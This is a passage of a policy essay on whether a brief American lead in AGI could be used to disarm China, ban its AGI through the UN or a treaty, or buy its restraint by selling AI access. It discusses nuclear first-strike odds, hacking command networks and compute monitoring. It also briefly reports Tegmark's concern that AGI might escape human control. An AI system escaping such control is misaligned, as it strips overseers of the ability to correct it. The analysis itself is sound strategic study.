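Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon notes that smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and thinks a state could likewise smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's cities and hide them there. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, that can reach a coast without passing through any missile defence.

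### Cutting the chain of command

If Chinese leaders couldn't get an order to their forces, the United States might destroy the weapons before they were used. The attackers would have to get into the command networks beforehand, stay hidden, and block or delay the order for long enough. Fearon thinks such a disruption would be temporary, so physical attacks or the fall of the government would have to follow.

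Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to disarm a nuclear-armed rival, and the hardest to assess. China may be more vulnerable to it than Russia or the United States. Its nuclear command is highly centralised, and its soldiers need orders both to take warheads out of storage and to fire them, so a few hours of confusion could do more harm than in a country that keeps its missiles ready.

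Nuclear states prepare for this danger by running several networks on different frequencies and software, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. By most accounts, the Soviet Union designed Perimeter, a system that would give local commanders authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff didn't respond. Fearon suggests combining encryption with printed tables of random codes, which nobody can steal through a computer. If China found American malware in its command networks, it might also conclude that an attack was about to begin.

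### Swarms of small drones

Aschenbrenner suggests that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines, find the nuclear weapons and sabotage them. Each drone would need enough power to reach its target, a way past doors and guards, and the means to do some damage.

An attack might not have to do much damage to stop a missile from launching. In early 2024 American intelligence reported that some Chinese silos had lids too faulty for the missiles to launch effectively, so jamming a lid could be enough. Cheap drones have already destroyed nuclear-capable aircraft. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* quotes an analyst on Ukraine's 2025 raid on Russian airfields, in which a $500 drone destroyed a bomber worth tens of millions. Those bombers were parked in the open, however, unlike missiles in silos.

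Palm-sized military drones now fly for about half an hour, and China's new silo fields are deep inland, so somebody would have to carry the drones most of the way and release them near hundreds of separate sites. If Chinese guards found one early, they would start looking for the rest. The attacker would also have to manufacture the drones. Fearon uses drone swarms as his example of a brilliant AGI design that still needs factories, production processes and "a thousand tiny policy decisions". Hiding a few thousand larger drones near known silos in advance seems more practical than using a billion mouse-sized ones, but it would do nothing about submarines.

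### Three hundred launchers

Suppose the leader combined these methods and had a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. With 300 launchers, roughly the number of Chinese intercontinental launchers that may have missiles, three would survive on average. If each attack succeeded or failed independently, the chance that none survived would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the leader had a 99% chance of destroying each of China's 300 loaded launchers, there would still be a 95% chance that at least one survived. If China loaded all 475 of its intercontinental launchers, the same success rate would leave less than a 1% chance of destroying them all. Most Chinese warheads have a yield of about 425 kilotons, nearly 30 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 300 launchers, the leader would need a success rate of about 99.98% against each, or fewer than one failure in 5,800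 attempts. Submarines make the task harder because each one missed would leave 12 missiles.

If missile defence stopped 90% of the surviving missiles, and each carried one warhead, the chance that none of the 300 got through would rise from 5% to 74%. Pimpale is therefore right that a leader with good defences wouldn't need a perfect first strike. If decoys reduced the interception rate to 50%, the chance would fall to 22%.

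Real launchers don't fail independently. Suppose all 300 depended on one command network, and the leader had a 99% chance of disabling it for long enough to destroy them all. The average number of surviving launchers would still be three, but there would be a 99% chance that none survived and a 1% chance that all 300 did. A shared weakness can thus make complete success far more likely.

The attacker's systems could share weaknesses too, if it chose every target using the same satellites and copies of the same AGI. If there were a 10% chance that China had found a way to fool these systems, the attacker would have at least a 10% chance of missing many launchers at once, however accurate its weapons were.

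Experts disagree about how much it matters if a few nuclear weapons survive a first strike. Winter-Levy says that most academics think even 10% of China's weapons would do so much damage that destroying the other 90% achieves little. American policy has long favoured what strategists call damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. AI can't settle that disagreement. But a president who expected to lose three cities would need an extraordinarily good reason to attack, and the prospect of China getting AGI six months later hardly seems good enough.

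### An attack that nobody can rehearse

The United States could practise parts of the attack. It could hunt its own submarines, fire at dummy silos, and check its tracking by predicting when a Chinese submarine would return to port. But it couldn't rehearse the whole attack against the real Chinese forces, because that would look like the start of a nuclear war. Malware for China's nuclear networks would have to work the first time, after tests on a model of them built from incomplete intelligence, whereas Stuxnet's makers could practise on real centrifuges of the right type.

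The United States also couldn't easily test whether the attack was reliable enough. To show with 95% confidence that failures were rarer than one in 5,800, it would need about 17,500 realistic trials in a row without a failure. It could run that many trials in simulation, but the simulations would leave out any Chinese countermeasure that American intelligence had missed. Fearon therefore doubts that AGI could reliably estimate the probability of success. The attack consists of thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody has data on anything like it.

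Leaders might believe the estimate anyway. Horowitz, who writes about specific military uses of AI, not AGI, warns that people tend to trust a technology too much when it is new. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews relied on a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, and fired on them. A leader whose country was six months ahead would have to decide whether to launch a nuclear attack while the technology was still new.

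### How long the weapons would take

Pimpale's satellites and interceptors would not be ready until the mid-2030s, even with AI doing much of the work. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would also take years to build a force that outclasses other armies. Physical work limits the speed of both plans. The Cipher Brief reports that armed forces take "not months but years" to turn AI into an advantage on the battlefield. With a lead of about half a year, a country would likely have only hacking and better analysis of existing data ready in time, neither of which destroys missiles.

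The leader could use existing nuclear missiles to disarm its rival, so some danger remains. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI creates new military advantages faster than the threatened state can adapt, and that very fast progress could open periods in which that state's ability to retaliate is vulnerable. Horowitz likewise thinks the risk would grow if AI, batteries and communications all improved faster than most experts expect. The case for a disarming strike would be much stronger if the leader's advantage lasted ten years.

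Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that a nuclear state able to disable all the others' weapons could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world. They "remain unsure" whether AGI could give a state that ability, partly because nuclear weapons are simple and don't depend on a shared network. They argue that if deterrence survives, the winner of the AGI race won't rule the world, although it could win more proxy wars and conflicts over places that its rivals wouldn't risk nuclear war to defend.

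Pimpale expects a rival that saw its second-strike capability in danger to respond early, by building more silos and submarines or by sabotaging the leader's AI before the gap grew too large. He also mentions a treaty limiting satellites and interceptors, but a leader would have little reason to sign one.

Other responses would make an accidental war more likely. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened state might let more people order a launch, build systems that fire automatically if nobody stops them, or threaten to set off a hidden stockpile large enough to disrupt the world's climate. China is already improving its ability to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land. The Pentagon counted about five Chinese early-warning satellites in early 2025. An American programme that never led to an attack could still push China further towards launch on warning.

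China would have a harder time disarming the United States if it led. American submarines can carry far more warheads than Chinese ones and sail straight into the open ocean, and China has much smaller nuclear forces to attack with. But one obvious American weak point is that, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States could give more people that authority if assassination by drone became a serious danger.

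### Destroying the chips overnight

Many of these objections would disappear if the leader could disarm China without killing anyone. The reader who argued with Gwern about Stuxnet supposed that China hawks expect this. The reader based the idea on a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a swarm of microscopic robots melts every advanced AI chip.

Gwern replied that people usually bring up this idea to make Yudkowsky look like a lunatic, and that it stops looking easy once you picture President Trump having to order it. Gwern argued that even if nobody died, China would have suffered an open act of war and a national humiliation that no major power would accept. It would ruin the Communist Party's claim to have made China strong. Americans would react to the same attack from China more fiercely than they did to Pearl Harbor or 11 September. Gwern also expected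 that if such weapons were on the way, governments would announce in advance that they would treat their use as an invasion or a nuclear strike.

The reader then imagined a button that would also destroy China's long-range weapons. Gwern pointed out that this was a different and more ambitious plan, and that China could replace the weapons. The reader thought a disarmed China would have to give in, and cited Iran's failure to respond when its allies Hamas and Hezbollah came under Israeli attack. But Iran still had its missiles, and has since fired them at Israel and at an American base, so its example is poor evidence of how a disarmed country would behave.

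Gwern's objection is decisive against a plan that destroys only the chips, because that plan would leave a humiliated China with about 620 warheads. The objection is weaker against a plan that removes every nuclear weapon, because an angry China could then do much less in response. But nobody has described a way to remove them all without bloodshed. Pimpale comes closest, proposing accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons that would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Conventional weapons might not be enough, because the new silo fields are, according to Kristensen and colleagues, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles.

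China could also rebuild its arsenal. In 2023 it had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium in or available for weapons, and its engineers would still know how to use whatever survived. To keep China disarmed, the United States would have to find that material and then monitor Chinese factories and laboratories for years, using soldiers if China refused to admit inspectors.

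## Banning rival AGI through the United Nations or a treaty

Inspectors would have a much easier job if China agreed to let them in. The United States, if it had the lead, could use international law to seek that agreement or legal authority to act without it. Gwern suggested a UN ban on rival AGIs, with approval for air strikes on China. A treaty that limited both countries would require fewer concessions from China and more from the United States.

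### What the Security Council can order

The Security Council has 15 member states and can impose duties on every country in the UN. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out its decisions. To act against a state, the Council goes through up to three steps:

1. It finds, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter doesn't define a threat, so the Council could decide that an AGI programme was one.
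2. It orders measures short of force under Article 41, such as an end to trade or communications.
3. If it thinks those measures are inadequate, it can turn to military action under Article 42. In practice it authorises willing countries to fight, as it did in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

The UN Security Council has imposed one-sided technology bans before. In July 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which other countries could continue, and in December it added sanctions. China and Russia voted for both resolutions, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

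A similar resolution against China would fail. Under Article 27 it would need nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) could veto it by voting no. China could veto a ban on its own AGI, because the rule that makes a country abstain from some votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes doesn't cover sanctions or force. Russia would have reason to veto it too, since a ban on rival AGIs would cover any that Russia built. The United States couldn't remove the veto first, because a Charter amendment takes effect only if all five permanent members ratify it.

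In 1950 the Council did back a war that a permanent member opposed. The Soviet delegate had been boycotting its meetings since January because the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat. Two days after North Korea invaded the South on 25 June, the Council recommended that UN members help repel the attack. The Soviet delegate returned in August and blocked further action. The government in Beijing has held China's seat since 1971, so it has no such reason to boycott, and it would be very unlikely to miss a vote on bombing its own data centres.

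The United States then took its case to the General Assembly, where every member has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters, and important recommendations need two thirds of the votes cast. In November 1950 it adopted the Uniting for Peace procedure, which lets it recommend joint action when a veto blocks the Security Council. In February 1951 it found that Communist China had committed aggression in Korea, and in May it recommended an embargo on arms and strategic materials.

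This is probably the closest the UN has come to Gwern's scenario, and it happened only once Chinese soldiers were fighting UN forces. Under Uniting for Peace, the Assembly can recommend force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A threat isn't enough, so the Assembly couldn't recommend force against an AGI programme that had harmed nobody. Without the Council's approval, a country may use force only in self-defence, and most lawyers would say this doesn't cover an attack on a rival's research.

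A one-sided ban could win at most a favourable vote in the UN General Assembly. The vote would not bind China, but it might help Washington persuade other countries to stop selling China chips and chipmaking machines or renting it computing power.

Even the vote would be hard to win. The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States and one by China, but neither required anybody to give anything up. Werbach (2025) writes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the United States has since been "aggressively dismissing global governance for AI", and expects China's influence in international organisations to grow as a result. If the United States led and sought a ban, it would be asking for a global rule that exempted itself after opposing such rules for years. If China led and asked for the same thing, the United States, Britain and France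 could each veto it in the Security Council.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, asked the UN to put atomic energy under international control. The General Assembly's first resolution, passed that January, had set up a commission to work out how to do this.

The American proposal began as a report by a group under two officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplying many of the ideas. The group thought inspections alone would fail, because if countries ran their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to prove that a legal plant was secretly supplying a bomb programme. It therefore wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any enrichment plant under national control would then break the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

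President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch thought it needed penalties. In his speech to the commission on 14 June 1946 he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, and insisted that no country should be able to veto it. He left the timetable to the treaty, but the order was roughly as follows:

1. All countries accept the authority and the punishments.
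2. The authority surveys the world's uranium and takes over the mines, including Soviet ones.
3. It takes control of the plants, and its inspectors get access to each country.
4. Once the system is working, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over the remaining knowledge of how to make them.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and would discuss controls separately. He also refused to give up the veto.

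The Soviet Union had understandable reasons to object to the order of steps in Baruch's plan. Inspectors would have found its secret bomb programme and learned much about possible targets for American bombs while the United States still had them. If the plan had then collapsed, or Congress had refused to give up the bombs at the last step, the Soviet Union would have lost its programme while the United States kept its bombs. Even after the last step, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. And without a veto, the Soviet Union could not have blocked punishment by a UN in which most members sided with the United States.

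The Americans also had a fair reason not to destroy their bombs first. If they had done so and Stalin had cheated, they would have had to rebuild their arsenal while he was building his. Countries can sometimes solve this problem by disarming in small, simultaneous steps, so that neither loses much if the other cheats. That works for bombs, which they can destroy a few at a time, but not for knowledge.

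Perhaps no version of the plan would have worked. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his spies were supplying American designs. Still, the Americans didn't make the plan easy for him to accept. They tested a bomb in the Pacific on 1 July 1946, just over two weeks after Baruch's speech. On 30 December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

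An American government with AGI would face the same difficulty over who goes first and would have far less time to resolve it. The UN Atomic Energy Commission took six and a half months to vote on the Baruch Plan, and a lead in AGI might last only about that long. China would also have better reason than Stalin did to expect to catch up on its own, since its laboratories have repeatedly caught up with American ones within months.

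### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered

Most countries did later agree to do without nuclear weapons, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let international inspectors check. In return, the treaty recognises their right to nuclear energy, and the nuclear states promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Members also benefit from their neighbours' restraint, which probably matters more to many of them than either of these concessions.

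The treaty has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. But the treaty never required a major power to give up weapons that its rival would keep. Any country that had tested a bomb before 1967 counted as a nuclear state. This covered all five permanent members of the Security Council, including China, which first tested a bomb in 1964.

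The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have let China keep its nuclear weapons and barred India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, from building any. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to sign it, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. If the United States built AGI first and then proposed a similar ban before China succeeded, China would be in India's position, but with more money and a nuclear arsenal. The treaty's offer of civilian nuclear technology didn't satisfy India. An AGI leader could offer much more in exchange for restraint, but it would also be asking its rivals to give up more.

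### A limit on both countries

Steven Adler proposes "verifiably yielding" as an alternative to a one-sided ban. Both countries would stop short of certain capabilities, and each could check that the other had done so. The two governments could agree to this without the UN, at least at first, so the veto wouldn't matter. They would still need a way to catch cheating, and Adler says researchers have barely studied how to confirm that a country is not building AGI.

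Vice President JD Vance raised the same problem when an interviewer asked whether the United States might pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know. If America paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls this the assurance dilemma and proposes to solve it by monitoring compute. Chips, like uranium, can be counted and traced, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

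AI training is harder to inspect than uranium enrichment. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium and so judge whether it is preparing fuel or a bomb. But calculations leave no physical trace, so an inspector can't tell whether a chip was used last month to train a banned model or to recommend videos. Nuclear inspectors also set their schedule by "breakout time", the time a state would need to produce enough material for one weapon. Nobody can estimate an equivalent for AI with any confidence, because new capabilities sometimes appear unexpectedly.

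| Method | What inspectors could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Records of chip production and sales | Roughly how many chips each country has | Smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Electricity and heat | Where the large data centres are | Small sites, and what any site is computing |
| Visits to data centres | How many chips there are and how cables connect them | What the chips computed before the visit |
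| Monitoring devices built into chips | Whether a calculation breaks the rules | Older chips, and chips made without the device |

As a rough estimate, suppose training AGI takes 100,000 chips for 100 days. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need 1,000 days. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it would draw 14 megawatts. Many factories draw at least that much, so satellites might not be able to tell the site apart from them.

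Better methods would help a country that cheats. If they cut the compute needed by two thirds in a year, a country that waited a year could then finish the project on its hidden chips in about 11 months. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites over time. But they would have many chances to find a project that runs for months. If they had a 10% chance each month of finding the site, through a defector or an unusual electricity bill, they would have about a 69% chance of finding it within those 11 months.

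A ban on running AGI would be much harder to check than a ban on training it. The same 10,000 chips could run 20,000 instances of a model that was stolen or trained before the treaty, at the rate assumed earlier for a leader's fleet. Inspectors would also have trouble proving that nobody had kept a copy of the weights. A mutual limit is therefore far easier to police if it starts before either country has AGI, which is a problem for any plan to negotiate from a lead.

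Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse put most of their hope in monitoring devices. Under a design that Ammann helped to develop, a secure processor on each chip would monitor the data going in and out and block calculations that broke the agreed rules, such as a training run above a certain size. It would keep the details private, and would disable the chip if somebody tampered with it. They think this is technically feasible, and it may be. But chips already in use don't have the device, and a country six months ahead couldn't replace them all in that time. China would also have to build the device into the chips it is developing to replace American ones.

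The countries would then have to decide who could change the rules. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest that a quorum of authorised parties should approve each update. If the others could outvote China, it could object, as Gromyko did to Baruch's plan, because its opponents could use updates to its chips against it. If China and the United States each had a veto, either could block tighter rules. Both would probably insist on a veto before joining, which would make the treaty slow to respond to new training methods.

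### The talks in 2026

The two governments began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces the contacts that followed, up to May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to launch a new government dialogue on AI.

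The first round took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two sides formally established the dialogue and agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

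The channel could be useful if, for example, an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. The White House said that both governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text, quoted beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

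Two days after the agreement, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted a fair system of global AI governance with the UN at its centre and was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). China gives up little by saying this, since it has a veto in the Security Council and the support of many governments in the General Assembly. Still, the statement suggests that Beijing would discuss rules that applied to everyone.

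Trump has been less keen, saying in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that he opposed global regulation of AI when the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In the official Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

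Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. The promise would not restrict AGI development, because a country could keep it and still have millions of AGI instances planning its military operations.

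By early December 2026 the two countries had a place to talk but no limits on what they could build. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that this is about as much as anyone can expect for now. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible yet. He recommends that each country make its own AI safer for its own reasons, while sharing some methods for testing models and learning what the other does. That could reduce accidents and correct some of the worst assumptions on both sides. It wouldn't stop a country that is behind from building AGI, and Sheehan accepts that it may not be enough.

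Werbach sees another obstacle to anything stronger in the fact that some of the most dangerous uses of advanced AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, are also useful to armies and spies, so neither country is likely to give them up. Sun Chenghao, a contributor to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, similarly calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and would rather look for red lines that both sides can accept.

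### Whether a lead helps the negotiator

Advocates of racing might say that China will agree to limits only when it is clearly losing. Adler thinks the United States might need a dominant lead to get China to yield, and he doubts that it can count on one. How much a smaller lead would help depends on what China expects to happen if it refuses.

Take the figures from the example of a preventive strike, in which the United States gets 80% of what is at stake while it alone has AGI and 50% once China has it too. China gets 20% and then 50%. If the lead lasts w years out of the next 20, China's average share from refusing a ban and carrying on is:

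(20% × w + 50% × (20 − w)) ÷ 20

If the United States led by half a year, China's share would be just over 49% if it kept racing. A one-sided ban would hold China at 20% for the whole period, so China would refuse. Fear of a disaster could change its mind, but a ban would look as good as racing only if China thought the race had about a 60% chance of destroying everything at stake.

A mutual limit that left each side with 50% would suit China well. It should suit the United States too, because a half-year lead would raise the American average only to about 51%, and a 2% chance of disaster would wipe out that gain. An American president who believed the lead would be permanent would expect 80% from racing, and would prefer the limit only if he put the chance of disaster above 37.5%. These numbers are made up and leave out the risk of cheating, but they illustrate how the disagreement depends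 on how long the lead is expected to last. The people most confident in a lasting lead have the least reason to offer a fair treaty. Those who expect a short lead have more reason to offer one, but little to threaten China with.

At least once, a country has successfully negotiated arms control from a position of strength. In 1921 the United States was building what would have been the world's strongest battle fleet. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, many of them unfinished. Britain accepted equality with the United States in these ships, and Japan accepted three fifths of the American tonnage. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, when Japan's withdrawal took effect.

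A country with a brief AGI lead seems closer to Baruch's position than to Hughes's. Hughes's lead helped him because Japan couldn't hope to match American shipyards, and because he offered at the start to scrap warships that everyone could see and count. Baruch left the American concessions until last and made his offer to a rival that expected to have the bomb soon. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up.

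American policy gives China some reason to expect a trap. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A country can sensibly compete while it negotiates, and Sheehan advises Washington not to trade chip controls for promises about safety. But if the same government announced AGI and then asked to inspect Chinese data centres, Beijing would suspect it of trying to make its lead permanent, or at least of looking for targets to attack.

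Long negotiations would add to the suspicion. If the leader kept improving its AGI during the talks, or the follower kept training its own systems, the other side would think it was stalling. A temporary freeze on both sides could prevent this, but they would need a way to verify the freeze before they had agreed on any verification methods.

If China led, it could point to years of statements supporting human control and a central role for the UN. Washington would probably still reject a Chinese request for inspections, as Moscow rejected Baruch's. Being behind would also make it harder for Washington to answer Vance's question about whether the other side would really pause.

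## Selling or sharing AGI with the rival

A leader that can't force its rival to stop could offer it something in return for stopping. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* lists, as one possibility, sharing AGI with the Chinese Communist Party, or licensing it, "to buy them off". A sale would kill no one, and it could begin within days, since American companies already sell AI to most of the world. But the United States would have to offer something that China wanted more than its own AGI and that was safe to let China have.

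### Four things to sell

The leading country could offer its rival anything from medicine to the model's weights. The table starts with the goods that country can control most easily.

| What the leader supplies | What the follower gains | What the follower could copy | Whether the leader can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products made with AGI, such as medicines | The use of the product | The product, but very little about the AGI | It can stop deliveries, but can't make anyone forget a formula |
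| Metered access to a model on the leader's servers | AGI labour, in the amount it pays for | Part of the model's ability, through distillation | Yes, within minutes |
| Chips | Hardware to train or run any model, including its own | Little at first, because advanced chips are so hard to make | No, but it can stop new shipments and software updates |
| Weights | The whole model, in as many copies as its hardware can run | Everything except the methods used to train it | No |

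Metered access looks the most promising for a bargain, because it gives the buyer a lot and the seller can end it at any time. American companies have already cut off access to their models. OpenAI blocked developers in China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that Chinese firms control, wherever they operate. Some users got in anyway. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented distillation through networks of accounts that hid where they came from. American laboratories now share information to prevent it. An AGI seller could make distillation harder by limiting how much each customer bought, but it would then be offering China less.

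The buyer would give up some privacy. An aircraft maker in Shanghai that asked an American AGI to check a wing design would be sending the design to an American company, and perhaps to American intelligence. Open-weight models avoid this because, as Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, customers can run them on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they use them.

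Location also affects how much control the leader keeps over chips and weights. Washington can't switch off an ordinary chip in Beijing, but it can put pressure on the owner of a data centre in Malaysia that rents chips to a Chinese company. The leader could also ship weights inside sealed servers that worked only while a licence lasted. But the follower would hold the servers and have a strong incentive to break into one, and a single success would give it the weights permanently.

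### Benefits in return for restraint

In the basic bargain, the follower freezes its largest training runs and lets inspectors verify the freeze, and the leader supplies AGI services while it lasts. The leader cuts off the services if the follower cheats, and the follower restarts its programme if the leader stops supplying them.

These threats would become unequal over time. After a few years, the follower's factories and hospitals would rely on the leader's AGI, while its own chips would be out of date and its best engineers would have found other work. A cutoff would hurt the follower more each year, and its threat to restart its own AGI program would worry the leader less.

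Leopold Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal only once it was clear that the United States was going to win decisively. They would get a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. He thinks they would negotiate because they would know they couldn't win. He also wants the United States to have a lead of perhaps two years, and the present gap is much smaller.

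Dario Amodei's "entente" of democracies would begin sharing AI's benefits earlier and with other countries. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay in which the coalition offers these benefits to "a wider and wider group of countries" that support its strategy of promoting democracy, until its opponents are so isolated that they are better off if they "give up competing with democracies". Beijing would probably find Aschenbrenner's terms easier to accept, because they include a promise to leave its government alone.

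Amodei compares his plan to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Such offers had mixed results. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. In 1963 the United States had also agreed to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. After the test, Congress tightened the conditions for nuclear exports, American deliveries ended, and France took over as supplier in the early 1980s.

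Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, objects to the race that has to come before Amodei's offer. He calls it a suicide race because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so both countries would lose if either succeeded, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He also expects that if the United States rushes to build AGI, China will race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He would rather have each country set binding safety standards for AI in its own interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell any "tool AI" that met the standards, but AGI would have to wait until its developers could give a quantitative guarantee that they could control it.

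One reader replied that the choice depends on how you weigh the danger of permanent dictatorship against that of losing control of AI, and guessed that Amodei considers dictatorship much more likely. Tegmark answered that even then, it would be crazy for either country to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. Another reader asked what the United States should do if China clearly refused to cooperate and raced for AGI with weaker safety plans. This is the hardest case for Tegmark's proposal, because standards that each country adopts for its own sake won't restrain a government that doesn't share his fears.

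Tegmark notes that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that AI might escape human control, and only predict that they will avoid it. If they are wrong, the leader will have nothing to sell, since a country can't safely license a system it doesn't control. If the leader does control its AGI, Tegmark's argument is no reason to withhold the benefits. Whether the offer makes sense then depends on what each side would get from it.

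### What the follower stands to lose

A follower that is only months behind will soon have AGI anyway. The deal would let it use AGI a little earlier, but would make it dependent on a supplier that could cut it off.

Suppose China expects to build its own AGI in w years. The deal gives it w extra years of AGI. If the United States later cuts it off, China goes without AGI for the r years that it needs to rebuild its programme. If P is the chance of a cutoff and each year of AGI is worth the same, the deal pays only if:

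P < w ÷ r

If China is six months behind and would need two years to rebuild after being cut off, it should accept the deal only if it thinks the chance of ever being cut off is below 25%. If it is two years behind, as Aschenbrenner assumes, it would gain from the deal at almost any risk. His plan is therefore consistent, but it works only with such a long lead.

The formula leaves out some benefits of the deal for China. China would save the cost of its own programme, and if the American AGI kept improving, China would keep getting better systems than it could build. But the formula also treats every year as equally valuable. The United States would be most likely to cut China off during a crisis, over Taiwan for instance, when China would need AGI most. A cautious government in Beijing would therefore probably want the risk of a cutoff to be well under 25%.

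### Chip sales as a trial run

American chip sales to China are the closest thing to a test of this bargain, though the United States never asked China to stop its AI programme in return. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that added worldwide licensing requirements and, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025), controls on the weights of closed models. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

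Trump then loosened the older restrictions. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States got 25% of the proceeds (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). From 15 January 2026 officials judged applications case by case instead of presuming they should be denied. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of those to US users, and buyers had to keep out unauthorised remote users.

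The government tightened access again with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. About 760 H200s would reach the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally abolished the Biden administration's controls on weights, so weights no longer have their own export category, even though they are the only item on the list that a seller can never take back.

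A Chinese buyer would have had trouble telling what the American government wanted. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. When BIS (2026) announced the tighter rule, it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

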